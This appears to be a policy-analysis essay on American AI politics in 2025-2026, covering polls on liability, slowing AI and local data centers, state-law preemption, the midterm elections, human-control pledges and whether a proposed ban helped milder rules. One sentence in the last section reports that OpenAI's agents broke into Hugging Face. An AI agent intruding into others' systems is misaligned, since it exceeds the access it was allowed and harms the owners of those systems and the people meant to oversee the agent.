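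There is little polling evidence on public support for liability. AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reports that 73 percent of voters in an older poll wanted AI companies to pay for harm their technology causes. The institute's 2026 survey did not offer liability as a separate choice. Its "no regulation" option placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users, so the 78 percent who rejected it may have included people who wanted lawsuits but had no interest in safety standards.

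Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which reports on a September 2026 poll. A Quinnipiac University poll from the same month combined the two options, and nearly eight in ten people favored slowing or stopping, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). In the Quinnipiac poll, 69 percent also thought it important to stay ahead of China. Many people must therefore want both, though respondents did not have to choose between them.

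Democrats and Republicans differ more over the speed of AI development than over safety standards. The gap between them was 22 percentage points on whether AI was developing too fast, 17 on preferring a ban to no regulation, and only 5 on preferring guardrails to no regulation. At least so far, Cowen's prediction of polarization fits slowdowns better than safety standards.

Wide support is also shallow in some respects. When Verasight asked respondents whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to decide whether a model was safe, 56 percent said they weren't familiar enough with the matter to have an opinion. None of the questions in the table covered what people would give up, such as cheaper services or earlier medical treatments.

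### State laws, data centers and the midterms

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's SB 53 still took effect in January 2026.

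Only 16 percent of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Another 20 percent would have let states set their own rules, and half would have let them do so until Congress passed a federal law. The question did not specify how strong that law would be, so a weak federal standard that overrides stronger state laws could satisfy the largest group of voters and still reduce developers' duties. The Senate draft of autumn 2026, which would override state AI laws, raised the same problem.

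Trump opposed a slowdown mainly because of China. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in September, according to Stanciuc. The next day he claimed that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and inactive, and thought major safety legislation unlikely before a serious incident. Two weeks later Trump and the companies signed the voluntary White House accord instead.

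Voters had more influence over data centers than over AI models. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centers, by CNBC's count. They opposed data centers on nearly every measure, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among opponents' reasons.

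These votes show why a direct restriction can sometimes pass more easily than a safety standard. A data center visibly burdens one town, while its benefits go mostly to people elsewhere, so here the opponents have the concentrated interest. But a local ban does little about dangerous models, because the developer can build in another county.

Poll numbers on data centers also depend on the choices offered. Quinnipiac found that 72 percent would oppose one in their community, up from 65 percent in March. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which offered a neutral option in its February and March survey, found only 49 percent opposed, with 21 percent in favor and 30 percent neutral. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for banning local data centers fell from 57 to 38 percent when the alternative included safety rules for the AI inside them and help for workers, so some people who support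 a ban would accept data centers under those conditions.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the same elections and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI decided few races outside some local contests, though the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favored safety rules did well. Before the election, 23 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. Strong legislation is more likely after the Democratic wins, but Trump can still veto it.

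### Promises of human control

Governments found it easier to agree on principles than on limits. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

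On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) proposes a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and disclosure of risks and incidents. Britain would pursue the compact as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law.

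Ortutay and Sanders reported that about eight in ten Americans want their government to make human control a priority, so leaders risk little by endorsing it. Until someone defines control and checks for it, a developer can promise it without changing what it does. The statements from Shenzhen gave inspectors nothing to check. A disclosure rule in the Manchester Compact could change that, since governments can at least tell whether a developer has filed a report.

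### Did the threat of a ban help milder rules?

A demand for a ban may make less drastic rules look reasonable. Sanders was already campaigning to outlaw the most advanced AI when the four chief executives endorsed a slower pace in September 2026. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, and cited Sanders's proposal as the more extreme alternative. The White House accord came 17 days after the executives' pledge, and senators were soon drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models.

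The sequence fits the theory, but other causes could explain it just as well. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, more than a thousand AI company employees had asked the government that month to prepare for slower development, and an election was approaching. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, a year before the Sanders-Casar bill. No executive or senator has publicly said that fear of the ban changed their position.

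Public support for milder rules also predates the Sanders-Casar bill. June 2026 surveys by the AI Policy Institute and Verasight found that large majorities already favored required reviews and the power to block a risky release. The bill therefore cannot have created that support, though it could have persuaded politicians to act on it.

Experiments on other causes give a further reason for doubt. In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg described moderate and radical groups in the animal rights and climate movements to 2,772 people. Support for the moderates rose when the radicals used extreme tactics, such as destroying property. Radical demands alone did not have this effect, so a bill in Congress, which makes a radical demand through ordinary tactics, may not have it either.
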